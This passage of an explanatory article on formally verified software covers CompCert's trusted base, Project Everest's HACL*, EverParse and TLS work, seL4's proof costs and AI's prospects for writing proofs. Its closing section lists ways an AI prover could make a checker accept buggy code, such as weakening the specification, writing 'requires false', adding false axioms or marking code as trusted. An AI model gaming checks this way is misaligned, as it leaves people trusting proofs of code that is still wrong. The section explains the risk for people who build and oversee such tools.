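That is where the function receives a and b, so the checker accepts. Suppose the allocator had put c in R1 instead. The second line would become `R1 = R1 + R1`, which requires R1 to hold both c and a beforehand. But the first line would have overwritten a with c, so the checker would reject the proposal. With a = 3 and b = 4, the bad code would have returned 14 instead of 10.

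Rideau and Leroy proved that whenever the checker accepts, the two versions of the code behave the same. The theorem doesn't depend on how the second version was produced, so the allocator can be arbitrarily complicated, or even make random choices, and nobody has to redo the proof when it changes. The checker needed 900 lines of proof, against more than 10,000 for a complete proof of CompCert's original allocation passes. It raised no false alarms on CompCert's test programs, added about 6% to compilation time and caught several mistakes in one of Rideau and Leroy's own methods for moving variables to memory.

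This is translation validation, but unlike the tools in the seL4 binary check, CompCert's checkers have proofs of their own.

The drawback is that compilation can fail on a good program. According to a page from Inria, the compiler stops with an error if the OCaml code doesn't find a colouring that passes the check. Blazy, Robillard and Appel avoided this by proving a colouring algorithm correct, but their proof is 4,800 lines long. For most purposes the checker seems the better choice, since a compiler that stops with an error does far less harm than one that produces wrong code.

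The same pattern works for other optimisations. The official CompCert leaves instructions roughly in their source order, which isn't the fastest order on simpler processors. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a modified version in which an unproved program rearranges the instructions. A proved checker then runs both orders on symbols instead of numbers to see whether they are equivalent.

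### What users still have to trust

According to the manual, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations. Most of the other 10% is at the start and end of compilation. A separate preprocessor expands macros and included files before CompCert sees the program, and since preprocessing has no mathematical specification, nobody can state a theorem about it. CompCert's parser has been proved to follow a formal grammar, but elaboration, which simplifies the parsed program and works out its types, has not been verified.

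At the other end, the proof stops at a data structure that represents assembly instructions. Unproved OCaml code prints it as text, and a standard assembler and linker turn the text into an executable file. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) shows that the OCaml code also expands some entries into several real instructions, such as those that copy a block of memory or set up a function's stack space. This expansion is left to the OCaml code partly because it is awkward to express in CompCert's model, which treats memory as a collection of separate blocks, while a processor has a single range of addresses. For some processors, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool called Valex that compares the finished executable with CompCert's assembly code.

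The theorem also depends on the definitions of the source and target languages. Leroy thought that the definition of C was perhaps the most delicate part of the trusted base, because no proof can show that it agrees with the English text of the standard. People can test the definition with CompCert's interpreter, which runs programs directly according to it. On Blazy's array example, the interpreter stops and reports undefined behaviour. Disagreement over the meaning of C can also prevent two proofs from being combined. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who argues that CompCert would not complete seL4's chain of proof, because the two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about C.

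The processor models also leave gaps. When a 32-bit number sits in a 64-bit register, the platform's conventions determine whether the upper half must be zero, must repeat the number's sign bit or can contain anything. CompCert's model doesn't describe registers at this level, so whoever adds a new processor has to keep the convention consistent by hand. If code from another compiler calls a function compiled by CompCert under a different convention, the result can be wrong. CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimisation could use this assumption to delete a check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

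The remaining items are tools. Rocq checks the proofs, its *extraction* feature translates the verified compiler into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler compiles the OCaml code into an executable. An error in any of them could undermine the result. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely to happen by accident. The bugs they list came from the specifications and the unproved code, and they know of no extraction error that has made CompCert produce wrong code.

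Monniaux and Boulmé point out a subtle risk where proved code calls unproved OCaml code, as it does for register allocation. A Rocq function always gives the same answer for the same input, but an OCaml function may not, because it can keep a counter, for example. They built a small example in which Rocq proves that two calls to a function give equal results, but the extracted program finds them unequal. Some of CompCert's unproved functions do store values that change. This could cause an error only if the compiler called one of them twice on the same input and relied on equal answers, which Monniaux and Boulmé think is unlikely but can't fully exclude.

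### Use in industry

Blazy reported in August 2023 that companies used CompCert for emergency power generators and navigation algorithms in flight control. Later that year, Monniaux's *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* also mentioned fly-by-wire controls in commercial aircraft, where software carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

Such software must pass a qualification process under the aviation standard DO-178, with reviews, analysis and extensive testing. According to Blazy, a fly-by-wire program has between 100,000 and a million lines of code, most of which a generator produces from block diagrams. Reviewers need to trace the diagrams' variables through to the assembly code. The older way to make this possible was to do no register allocation, so that every variable stayed where a reviewer could find it. With CompCert, engineers can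 annotate the places and variables that matter. The compiler treats each annotation as an observable event, so the semantic preservation theorem guarantees that the annotations stay in the right order relative to one another and to the program's hardware accesses. The other variables can share registers.

The CompCert manual reports that code compiled with it runs about 10% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 1, but about twice as fast as GCC's without optimisation. A manufacturer that had switched optimisation off can therefore get faster code as well as a correctness proof. In a 2018 trial by Kästner and colleagues, cited by Blazy, a real-time application needed less stack memory and had a lower worst-case running time when compiled with CompCert. The case for CompCert is weaker where optimisation is already used, because it doesn't yet optimise loops. Monniaux notes that it also lacks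 many optimisations and security features of mainstream compilers, partly because developers consider them hard to prove correct.

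## What did HACL* and Project Everest verify?

Project Everest set out to build verified components that would fit into software people already used, whereas anyone who wants the guarantees of seL4 or CompCert has to switch to a new kernel or compiler. Microsoft Research began the project in 2016 and worked with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University.

The project targeted HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic. HTTPS relies on *TLS* (Transport Layer Security), which has two main parts. A *handshake* establishes who the server is and gives both sides the same secret keys. The *record layer* then uses those keys to encrypt the data and detect tampering. Researchers had recently found serious flaws in the design of TLS and in popular implementations. One flaw, Heartbleed, let attackers read memory from servers that used the OpenSSL library.

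### The plan and the result

The Project Everest team wanted to produce verified replacements for the whole HTTPS stack. In their retrospective, *Project Everest* (2026), team members Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues write that they accomplished "much (but not all)" of the plan.

| Part of the 2016 plan | What the team delivered |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms in C and assembly | A broad verified library, much of it as fast as the best unverified code |
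| Certificates, which tie a server's name to its key | A formal definition of their data format, with parsers in OCaml but not in C |
| TLS record layer | A fast implementation with a proof of cryptographic security |
| TLS handshake | A working implementation without a finished machine-checked proof |
| HTTPS itself, including cookies and security policies | Nothing, because the team concentrated on the layers below |

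Although it hadn't planned to, the team also verified a record layer for QUIC, a newer protocol that builds on TLS, and built a tool that generates parsers for Windows.

### From a formula to C code

HACL* is the project's library of cryptographic algorithms. Its developers wrote it in F*, a programming language whose types can express logical properties, so checking a program's types can also prove it correct. Most of the code uses Low*, a C-like subset of F* with arrays, pointers and fixed-size integers.

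Curve25519 is a good example of how this works. It lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network. Its arithmetic is modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that each operation keeps only the remainder after division by p. The code for multiplication goes through four stages:

1. **Mathematical specification.** Using integers of unlimited size, the product of a and b is (a × b) mod p. A cryptographer can compare this line with the published standard.
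2. **Low-level functional specification.** Processors work with 64-bit words, so the portable version splits each number into five pieces of 51 bits. It also avoids division, which is slow. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19, a product h × 2²⁵⁵ + l has the same remainder as 19h + l, which is much smaller. This specification describes the calculation on the pieces but doesn't mention memory. A proof in F* shows that it agrees with the mathematical specification.
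3. **Low\* code.** The program stores the pieces in arrays. Its type states which arrays must not overlap, which memory the function may change and what the output array must contain at the end. F* turns these claims into formulas and sends them to the SMT solver Z3. When Z3 gets stuck, the programmer adds intermediate steps.
4. **C code.** A compiler called KaRaMeL removes the proofs and translates the program into C. GCC, Clang or CompCert can then compile it.

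A small example shows the shortcut in the second stage. If p is 29, which is 2⁵ − 3, then 32 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by p. The product of 20 and 25 is 500, or 15 × 32 + 20. Replacing 32 with 3 gives 15 × 3 + 20 = 65. Since 65 is 2 × 32 + 1, the same replacement gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 500 by 29 directly leaves the same remainder, since 500 = 17 × 29 + 7.

In the real algorithm, each piece can overflow, and the program has to carry the excess into the next one. Omitting a carry may affect the result for only a tiny fraction of inputs, so random tests can easily miss the error, but it would make the proof fail.

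Splitting the proof in two also let different people work on the number theory and the memory management. The seL4 team's executable specification played a similar role.

The chain from proof to C is weaker than CompCert's in some respects. F* has no small kernel that checks finished proofs, so users must trust both its translation into formulas and Z3's answers. KaRaMeL is an unverified OCaml program. The team proved on paper that a simplified version of its translation was correct, but KaRaMeL now has more than 80 passes and many features that the proof didn't cover. Ahman and colleagues accepted these weaknesses because they wanted enough automation to verify a large library.

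### One proof for several algorithms

Many cryptographic algorithms can use any of several interchangeable parts. HKDF, for example, turns one secret into as many keys as a program needs. Its "expand" step uses HMAC, a hash function with a key, to compute a chain of blocks:

T₁ = HMAC(k, info ‖ 1), T₂ = HMAC(k, T₁ ‖ info ‖ 2), T₃ = HMAC(k, T₂ ‖ info ‖ 3), …

Here k is the secret, "info" describes what the keys are for, and ‖ joins pieces of data. If each block has 32 bytes and the program needs 80, the code computes three blocks and discards the last 16 bytes.

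HMAC can use various hash functions, including SHA-256 and Blake2. The HACL* developers wrote the expand step once, with HMAC as a parameter, in about 100 lines of code and proof. The proof assumes only that HMAC meets its specification. One more line produces a version for a particular hash function. F* substitutes the chosen hash function before KaRaMeL runs, so the C code is as direct as code written for that function alone.

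KaRaMeL also inserts a check on the size of an array in the C version of Blake2b. C limits how large an array can be on each platform, but HACL*'s model of memory has no such limit, so the proof doesn't cover this condition.

### Secret-independent timing

Timing channels are a serious danger in cryptographic code. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte authentication code with the correct one and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the code one byte at a time, with at most 256 attempts per byte, or 4,096 in total, instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

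Code has *secret-independent timing* if secrets never affect the branches it takes, the memory addresses it accesses, or the inputs to any instruction whose running time varies. This is a form of noninterference in which the observer sees the program's branches and memory addresses rather than its output.

HACL* enforces the rule through types. Each integer is either public or secret, and the library provides no way to divide secret integers, compare them to choose a branch or use them as array indices. A program that tries any of these fails the type check. The team proved on paper that programs following these rules have the required property in its model of Low*.

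However, the C compiler may undo this protection, so Blazy and her colleagues needed a separate proof for CompCert. Bhargavan does not claim that the protection is guaranteed in compiled versions of libcrux, a newer library from the verification company Cryspen.

### Verified assembly

Assembly code avoids that problem because no compiler changes it afterwards. It can also use special processor instructions, which Ahman and colleagues report can make an algorithm 8–10 times as fast as plain C. The team therefore needed a way to verify assembly if anyone was to use its library.

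The result was Vale, a language that looks like assembly but includes specifications. A simple program might copy the small number in register `rax` into `rbx`, then add `rax` to `rbx` twice. Its specification would require `rbx` to end up with three times the value in `rax`. The Vale tool translates the program into F* along with the outline of a proof, and F* checks the proof against a model of the processor. A short program then prints the instructions. Users have to trust the processor model and the printing program, but not the Vale tool, because a mistake in the tool makes the proof fail.

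To check for timing leaks, the team wrote a program that tracks where secrets go and proved that it never approves code that leaks them through branches or memory addresses. Pointers usually make this tracking hard, so programmers label each memory access as secret or public, and the proof of functional correctness confirms the labels. The team found a place where OpenSSL's code left secret data in memory after it finished. These guarantees cover only basic leaks, and attacks that exploit a processor's speculative execution remain an active research problem.

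Vale made a faster Curve25519 possible. Carries slow the algorithm down, so Intel added instructions that can handle two chains of carries at once. In 2017, Oliveira and colleagues published a fast implementation that used these instructions. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested until tests revealed several bugs. The Everest team then verified a version based on the same idea, with the basic arithmetic in Vale and the rest in HACL*. When it came out, it was faster than any other known implementation, verified or not.

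AES-GCM, the encryption method used for more than 91% of secure web traffic, was harder. The team's first assembly version was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's, so the team verified OpenSSL's design instead. That design processes six blocks at once while encryption runs 12 blocks ahead of authentication. One team member spent two days convinced that the code mishandled a rare case, then found and proved an invariant showing that the code handled it correctly. The verified version matched OpenSSL's speed.

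The team later found a less laborious approach. Programmers verify a simple version of the assembly, and transformations that have been proved correct rearrange it into a fast one. A genetic algorithm tried different arrangements for each processor generation and found some up to 27% faster than OpenSSL's code. Like CompCert's register allocator, the genetic algorithm needed no proof of its own. The team has not yet deployed this code.

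### EverCrypt

EverCrypt provides a common interface to the C and assembly code. When a program starts, EverCrypt detects which instructions the processor supports and picks the fastest suitable implementation. For Curve25519, this might be the Vale version on a recent Intel processor and the C version elsewhere. Both are proven to meet the same specification, so the choice can't change the result. The team also had to prove that calls from C to assembly pass data correctly, since each operating system has its own rules about which registers hold which values.

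Programs can change algorithms just as easily, because the code that sets up a hash function names the algorithm and every later call stays the same. This is useful when someone breaks an algorithm. Replacing the hash function SHA-1 took more than five years after attacks on it became feasible.

### EverParse and Windows

Programs that receive data from a network must first *parse* it, or work out where each part of a message begins and ends. Mistakes in parsing are a common source of security flaws. Suppose a message starts with a field giving its length, and an attacker writes 200 in that field but sends only 50 bytes. If the parser doesn't check the stated length against the number of bytes received, the program may read 150 bytes of whatever comes next in memory, which is how Heartbleed worked.

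EverParse generates verified parsers from descriptions of message formats. It combines small parsers for things like integers and lists, each with its own proof, using rules that preserve correctness, so developers don't have to prove each new parser correct from scratch. For security protocols, EverParse also proves that no message has two valid encodings, so an attacker can't alter the bytes without changing the meaning or making the message invalid. The team designed it for TLS, and it could read the notation in the TLS standard directly.

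In 2018, Barry Bond, an engineer on the project, suggested using EverParse to protect Windows. The team worked with Microsoft's engineers on the software that carries network traffic between virtual machines, and created a language called 3D for C programmers to describe message formats. EverParse turned about 5,000 lines of 3D, including many comments, into about 30,000 lines of verified C. The 3D code describes more than a hundred kinds of message in four protocols. Since 2021, the resulting parsers have checked the headers of every message entering or leaving this part of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

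The product teams imposed two further requirements. First, the parsers could not reduce throughput by more than 2%. They met this limit and were sometimes faster than the old code, because they read messages in place instead of copying them. Second, a parser must never read the same part of a message twice. Otherwise, a malicious virtual machine could set a length field to 40 when the parser checks it, then change it to 4,000 before the parser uses it. The team extended its proofs to rule out these repeated reads.

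Writing the specification was difficult because many of the formats had no published standard. The engineers had to work out what the old code accepted by reading it and comparing its behaviour with that of the new parsers on many inputs. They had to match the old behaviour closely enough to keep existing software working, but copying it too faithfully might preserve a mistake. The proof guaranteed that the generated parsers were memory-safe and followed the specification, but only the comparison with the old code could show whether the specification was right.

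### Why the handshake proof stopped

For TLS itself, the team began with *miTLS*, an earlier verified implementation that Microsoft and Inria researchers had written for research rather than everyday use. It supported TLS versions up to 1.2. The team meant the new version to run as efficient C, support TLS 1.3, and come with a proof that the code was secure as well as functionally correct.

The security proof is a different kind of task from proving that multiplication is correct. It has to show that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a tiny probability of learning the keys or impersonating the server, as long as the underlying cryptographic algorithms are secure. The team proved this for the actual implementation of the record layer, including the details of message formats.

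The handshake was harder because TLS 1.3 adds some of the information that distinguishes sessions only in the last step of deriving keys. Several sessions may therefore share intermediate keys, which makes a proof more complicated than if each session's keys were separate from the start. To deal with this, the team developed *state-separating proofs*, which divide a cryptographic argument into modules and replace real modules with ideal ones step by step. The method led to a detailed proof on paper that the final keys are secure if any of the secrets that go into them is secure.

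The team never connected that proof to the code. One attempt to express state-separating proofs in F* worked for simple constructions but less well for larger ones. Another group built a tool called SSProve in Rocq but didn't link it to miTLS. The pandemic ended the team's in-person meetings, and in 2020 the F* developers turned to deploying EverParse in Windows.

Ahman and colleagues also question their original attempt to relate the C-like code to the cryptographic argument in a single step. This required knowledge of the TLS standard, low-level programming, F* and cryptographic proofs, and no one on the team was an expert in all four. They think an intermediate model might have helped, as it had for HACL*. The seL4 and CompCert proofs support this view, since both depend on breaking a large gap into smaller ones.

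Microsoft used the unfinished implementation's handshake in early versions of its QUIC software, until the standard Windows library supported TLS 1.3. The team also found that drafts of TLS 1.3 let an attacker downgrade a connection to an older, weaker version. The published standard fixes this flaw.

### How far Bert13 closes the gap

Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust*, present a new implementation of TLS 1.3 called Bert13. Its language, Rust, prevents many memory errors by design. That matters because, according to Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, proofs about memory safety took up 90% of the time in earlier work on C and assembly. A tool called hax translates the Rust code for three different proof tools, as Hansen (2025), in *High Assurance Cryptographic Software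 using Rust and Rocq*, describes:

- **F\*** proves that the program doesn't crash and that it parses messages correctly.
- **ProVerif** proves that an attacker can't impersonate the server, and that stealing long-term keys later doesn't expose past sessions. It treats encryption as perfect and lets the attacker intercept, alter and replay messages.
- **SSProve** checks parts of the Everest team's paper proof about keys. Here the attacker can be any efficient algorithm, so the result rests on more realistic assumptions about cryptography.

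Ahman and colleagues write that Bert13 "in a sense" delivers the verified TLS 1.3 they had wanted. The qualification is important because the three tools use different models of the attacker and the code, and no single theorem combines their results.

In *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), the security company Symbolic Software identifies a more practical gap in Bertie, the published code for Bert13. The company audited the code during a public dispute with its developers at Cryspen. It reports that the client never checks who issued a server's certificate or whether it names the right site. An attacker could therefore create a certificate for any website and sign the handshake with the matching key. ProVerif's result about impersonation wouldn't protect the user, because the client would accept the attacker's key as the server's.

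The audit also reports that one malformed message can crash the program. Hansen describes a proof that the code doesn't crash, so the faulty lines must have been outside the proof, covered by a false assumption, or different in the verified version. The audit comes from a critic with a stake in the dispute, but it quotes the relevant code, so others can check both claims.

A chapter of the F* tutorial, *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, describes a different partial solution. AI agents implemented one common configuration of TLS 1.3 and proved that the code follows a formal description of the handshake. They also proved that a client and server that see the same messages derive the same keys. The description is several thousand lines long, so reading it cannot establish that it matches the standard. The developers therefore tested the program with OpenSSL, and it connected successfully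 as both client and server. The program uses OpenSSL's unverified code to check certificates and has no proof of cryptographic security. Together, the two projects cover much of what the Everest team left unfinished, but neither offers a verified TLS that a browser could adopt without changes.

### Why other developers adopted the components

Although the full stack never appeared, parts of it are in wide use:

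- **Firefox** uses about 17 algorithms from HACL*, along with the Vale version of Curve25519.
- **Linux** includes EverCrypt's Curve25519 as part of WireGuard.
- **Python** adopted HACL*'s hash functions and HMAC after someone found a security flaw in its earlier code.

Ahman and colleagues attribute this to several choices. Cryptographic algorithms have published standards, which provide a clear specification and make it easier to replace one implementation with another. Developers could copy a few files for the algorithms they wanted, whereas most cryptographic libraries have to be adopted whole. The verified code was also at least as fast as the code it replaced, and the team says many conversations with potential users would never have started otherwise.

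Readable C also mattered because it let engineers who knew nothing about F* review the code in the usual way, and they could maintain it if the researchers moved on. KaRaMeL keeps comments and produces code that looks handwritten. The proof would not cover changes made directly to the C, however. For Windows, engineers have always changed the 3D description and regenerated the parsers instead.

This is the team's own explanation of its success, and it does not compare the project with similar ones that made different choices. Some of the team's disappointments do support the explanation, however. EverCrypt's automatic choice of implementation was an interesting research problem, but outside users have not asked for it because most already had their own code for detecting processor features, and that code covered more platforms. They wanted components that fitted into their existing systems.

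Integrating HACL* into other software sometimes required new proofs. HACL* originally assumed that requests for memory always succeed, as CompCert does. Python's developers needed the library to handle failed requests, so the team changed its model and revised the proofs. A HACL* function is also correct only if its caller meets certain conditions, such as supplying arrays that don't overlap. F* can't check a caller written in ordinary C, so the team turned these conditions into checks that run with the program where it could.

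## What do such proofs cost, and is AI lowering the cost?

People must put in effort to prove a program correct, and again whenever they change it, as the changes to HACL* for Python show. The seL4 team kept unusually detailed records of both kinds of effort.

### Where seL4's person-years went

Published totals for seL4 run from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different things. Klein and colleagues break down the work on the kernel and its functional correctness proof:

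| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and general frameworks | 9.0 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8.0 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years in total, the figure usually given for the proof work specific to seL4. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about 12, probably because it includes the specifications. Its total of around 25 person-years also covers exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the same total for designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel. Most of these numbers are rough estimates. The team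 recorded hours weekly only for some of the later proofs.

The dollar figures differ more than the labour figures. Klein gives a cost of about $700 per line of code and 25 person-years of work, while Klein and colleagues give $362 per line and 22.7 person-years. The two papers must price labour differently, because for 8,700 lines of C, a person-year comes to about $240,000 in the first and $140,000 in the second.

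Both papers compare seL4's cost with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Klein admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the scheme mostly concerns security properties and involves work besides verification. The team spent more than five times the 4 person-years that a standard estimating tool predicts for a conventionally built kernel of the same size. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take about 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, if a team reused their tools and methods.

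The proofs that followed took about 8.5 more person-years. Proving integrity took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could work with the abstract specification. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, including 18.5 to remove the specification's free choices and repair the existing proofs to match. Checking the binary took about two person-years. Another two went into a formal language for describing which program holds which capabilities at startup, and a proof connecting it to the kernel's specification.

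### Proof-to-code ratios

The *proof-to-code ratio* is the number of lines of specification and proof per line of executable code. It differs greatly between the three best-known projects:

| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert (2009) | HACL* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable code | 7,500 verified lines of C | About 5,900 lines of Rocq | 135,000 generated lines of C and assembly |
| Specification and proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 36,000 lines of Rocq | Part of 245,000 lines of F* and Vale |
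| Ratio | 27 | 6 | 1.8 source lines per generated line |
| Effort | 11–12 person-years, or 20.5 with tools | About 3 person-years | 25 people initially, at varying levels of involvement, for all of Project Everest |

The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which reports 42,000 lines of Rocq, excluding comments and blank lines. About 14% of those lines implement the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the languages and 76% are proof.

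On these numbers, HACL* seems to need a fifteenth as much proof per line as seL4. Most of that gap comes from what each project counts. Programmers wrote seL4's C code by hand, whereas a compiler generated HACL*'s C code from source files that can each produce many versions of an algorithm. Noise*, a related library for secure messaging protocols, is an extreme case. According to Ahman and colleagues, its 40,000 lines of source could generate more than 3 million lines of C, which would make its ratio about 0.01, although somebody still had to write all 40,000 lines.

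The amount of automation also affects the ratio. A full build of Project Everest sends about 66,000 queries to Z3, which settle some 622,000 separate claims. Line counts leave out those proofs, whereas an Isabelle user would probably have to write at least a line for many of them. CompCert's ratio depends on writing its algorithms in a compact functional style and on excluding its unproved OCaml code. Even the seL4 figure is debatable, because the two refinement proofs make up only about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines. The rest are libraries and generated proofs, and leaving them out lowers the ratio to 22.

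Lines of proof per person-year may be a better guide to effort. The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of refinement proof per person-year. CompCert's 42,000 lines in three person-years come to 14,000 per person-year, though its figures include the compiler's code. Two projects are too few to establish a rule, but the similar rates suggest that the length of a proof is a reasonable measure of the work it took.

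### What a change costs

The amount of code in a change says little about how long the new proof will take. Klein and colleagues describe four kinds of change to seL4:

| Change | Size of the change | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| A system call that runs a short sequence of existing ones | A day's work | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months; altered 12% of the Haskell code and added 37% | 1.5–2 person-years |
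| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

A *reply capability* lets a program answer a message once. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before this feature was added, the kernel tightly controlled when capabilities were created and deleted, because these operations are safe only under many conditions. The new feature required the team to prove those conditions for many new paths through the code. Some turned out to be false, so the team had to handle special cases separately or change an invariant and prove it again for the entire kernel. This small feature took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

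The work of maintaining proofs affects which changes developers make. Andronick (2019) explains in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* that a change that breaks seL4's proofs cannot enter the main version until somebody has repaired them. By then her group was maintaining more than a million lines of Isabelle. Verified code can therefore lack improvements that its developers already know how to make. In 2014, the verified fastpath delivered a message in 227 processor cycles, while an unverified version took 188. The team also decided not to allow interrupts at more points during long kernel operations, because this would have required difficult new invariants. As a result, the kernel's worst-case delay in responding to an interrupt was about ten times longer than seemed achievable.

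However, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and fixing such bugs is a large part of maintaining ordinary software. The proof could also make new code simpler. In one case, an invariant showed that a single line could replace a 20-line optimisation.

Maintaining HACL* has meant keeping up with changes in its tools as well as its code. F* was changing so fast in 2017 and 2018 that the developers kept HACL* on an old version. Moving it to the current one later took nearly a year. They also stayed with a 2019 release of Z3 until 2024. During this time the team built Steel, a better system for reasoning about memory, but never moved HACL* to it because there was too much existing code to convert. Lean users faced a similar problem when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, and the conversion took several years even with purpose-built tools.

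Upgrading an SMT solver is risky because its proofs can be *unstable*. A solver such as Z3 searches for a proof by combining the facts it has been given, and it stops when it reaches a set limit. A new version, or even an extra fact unrelated to the theorem, may change the order in which it tries combinations. It can then reach the limit before it finds the proof, although the theorem is still true. A programmer has to work out which hint will make the proof succeed again.

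Project Everest's programs were especially prone to this when they used several separate pieces of memory, because Z3 had to prove repeatedly that changing one piece did not affect the others. One member of the team spent more than six months on a library for doubly linked lists, a basic data structure that programming students routinely implement as an exercise. Automation saves much of the writing but makes the remaining work harder to predict.

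### How cost grows with size

In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues used seL4's records to look for ways to predict how much effort a proof will take. They found that a system call's specification grows in proportion to its C code, and that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

Proofs grow faster than the statements they prove. Matichuk and colleagues (2015) measured the size of a statement by counting the definitions it depends on. In each of six projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of that number. If a theorem that depends on 100 definitions takes 200 lines to prove, one that depends on 200 would take about 800.

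Proof effort may grow faster than the kernel because each operation has to preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, that requires 100 small proofs. Doubling the kernel's size might double both numbers, which would require 400 proofs.

Together, these results imply that effort grows with the square of the amount of code, but the evidence is incomplete. The multiplier varied widely from project to project, so the rule can't predict how much effort a new one will take. The relationship was also much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Blanchette and colleagues later examined about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs and found a good fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those 50.

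### What would 100,000 lines cost?

Suppose a team wants to verify a system of 100,000 lines. At seL4's rate of 12 person-years for 7,500 lines, this would take 160 person-years, or eight years for a team of 20. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|
| The same cost per line as seL4 | 160 |
| Effort grows with the square of the size | About 2,100 |
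| As above, but the system splits into 20 independent parts of 5,000 lines | About 107 |
| The rate that Klein and colleagues expected for a second kernel | 80 |
| The rate for two file-system functions written in the language Cogent | 60 |

The figure of 107 person-years depends heavily on the program's structure. It assumes 20 parts of 5,000 lines, each of which takes 12 × (5,000 ÷ 7,500)², or about 5.3 person-years, under the square rule. It leaves out the effort of proving that the parts work together. Klein expected application code to be easier to divide up than a microkernel, but he still thought it infeasible in practice to prove functional correctness for systems of millions of lines.

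The lowest estimate comes from microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post about the seL4 group's later work. Cogent is a functional language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct, so people only need to reason about the Cogent program. The group used it to write a file system and verified two of its functions, which had 500 lines of code and needed 7,500 lines of proof. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. microkerneldude warns against reading too much into results from such small pieces of code.

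The figure of 160 may also be too low. It excludes the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on tools, and a system with different requirements may need new ones. It also comes from a project that succeeded, and an average that included projects that didn't get as far would be higher. Klein and colleagues list several. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished about 20% of its implementation proofs. Much later, the Verisoft XT project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, but verified a small, idealised substitute instead.

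The code would also have to stay fairly stable for years. If it changed as deeply as seL4 did when it gained reply capabilities, the team might spend much of its time redoing proofs.

### How much of the work could AI do?

Excluding the work of building the tools, seL4's code, specifications and proofs took 13.7 person-years, 11 of them for the proofs. If a machine had written the proofs without human effort, the total would have fallen by about 80%, to 2.7 person-years. That is less than the 4 person-years that an estimating tool predicts for an unverified kernel.

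Writing proofs is a promising task for AI because a proof assistant rejects a bad proof no matter who or what wrote it. An AI system can make thousands of failed attempts, and each one uses only computing time. Klein and colleagues wrote in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) that automated methods were not yet powerful enough to find large, deep proofs by themselves. AI agents have since written and verified a TLS 1.3 program for the F* tutorial, which shows how much automated methods have improved.

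Comparing that result with the years that the Everest team spent on TLS without finishing its proof would overstate how much work AI saves. The agents were proving something easier, which didn't include cryptographic security, and they started with a mature version of F*, which the Everest team had to develop as it went along. To measure the difference fairly, people and AI systems would have to prove the same theorem with the same tools.

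Ahman and colleagues expect AI to reduce the cost of specifications and maintenance as well as proofs, partly because people would need less expertise in languages like F*. They have already built agents that help write message-format descriptions for EverParse. A separate tool uses Z3 to generate test messages from each draft, and the agents use the results to improve the next draft.

AI may be able to help most safely with maintenance. When HACL* moves to a new version of F* or Z3, its theorems stay the same and only their proofs need repair. People have already reviewed those theorems, so they can accept any repair that passes the checker and leaves the statements and assumptions unchanged. New features are harder. Reply capabilities changed what the kernel does, so somebody had to decide how to change its specification.

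### How a prover can pass the checker without fixing the code

The danger is that an AI prover may be free to edit more than the proof. Take the overflowing midpoint from binary search again:

```
requires  0 <= lo and lo <= hi
ensures   lo <= result and result <= hi
code      result = (lo + hi) / 2
```

The `requires` line gives the permitted inputs and the `ensures` line says what must be true of the result. The checker should reject this program, because the result can be negative. The right repair, as before, is `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. But each of these edits would also make the checker accept the program, and none of them touches the faulty line:

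| Edit | Why the proof now succeeds |
|---|---|
| Require only `result <= hi` | A negative result is below `hi`, so the wrong answer meets the weaker specification |
| Add `hi <= 1000` to the permitted inputs | The sum can't overflow for numbers this small |
| Permit no inputs at all, by writing `requires false` | A claim about every permitted input is true if there are none |
| Add the axiom that a sum of two non-negative integers never overflows | The checker takes axioms for granted, including false ones |
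| Mark the function as trusted external code | The checker assumes that the function meets its specification and doesn't examine it |

A prover can do any of this without being deceptive. If its developers reward it whenever the checker reports success, training will favour these edits when they are easier than finding the bug. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, came about in much the same way.

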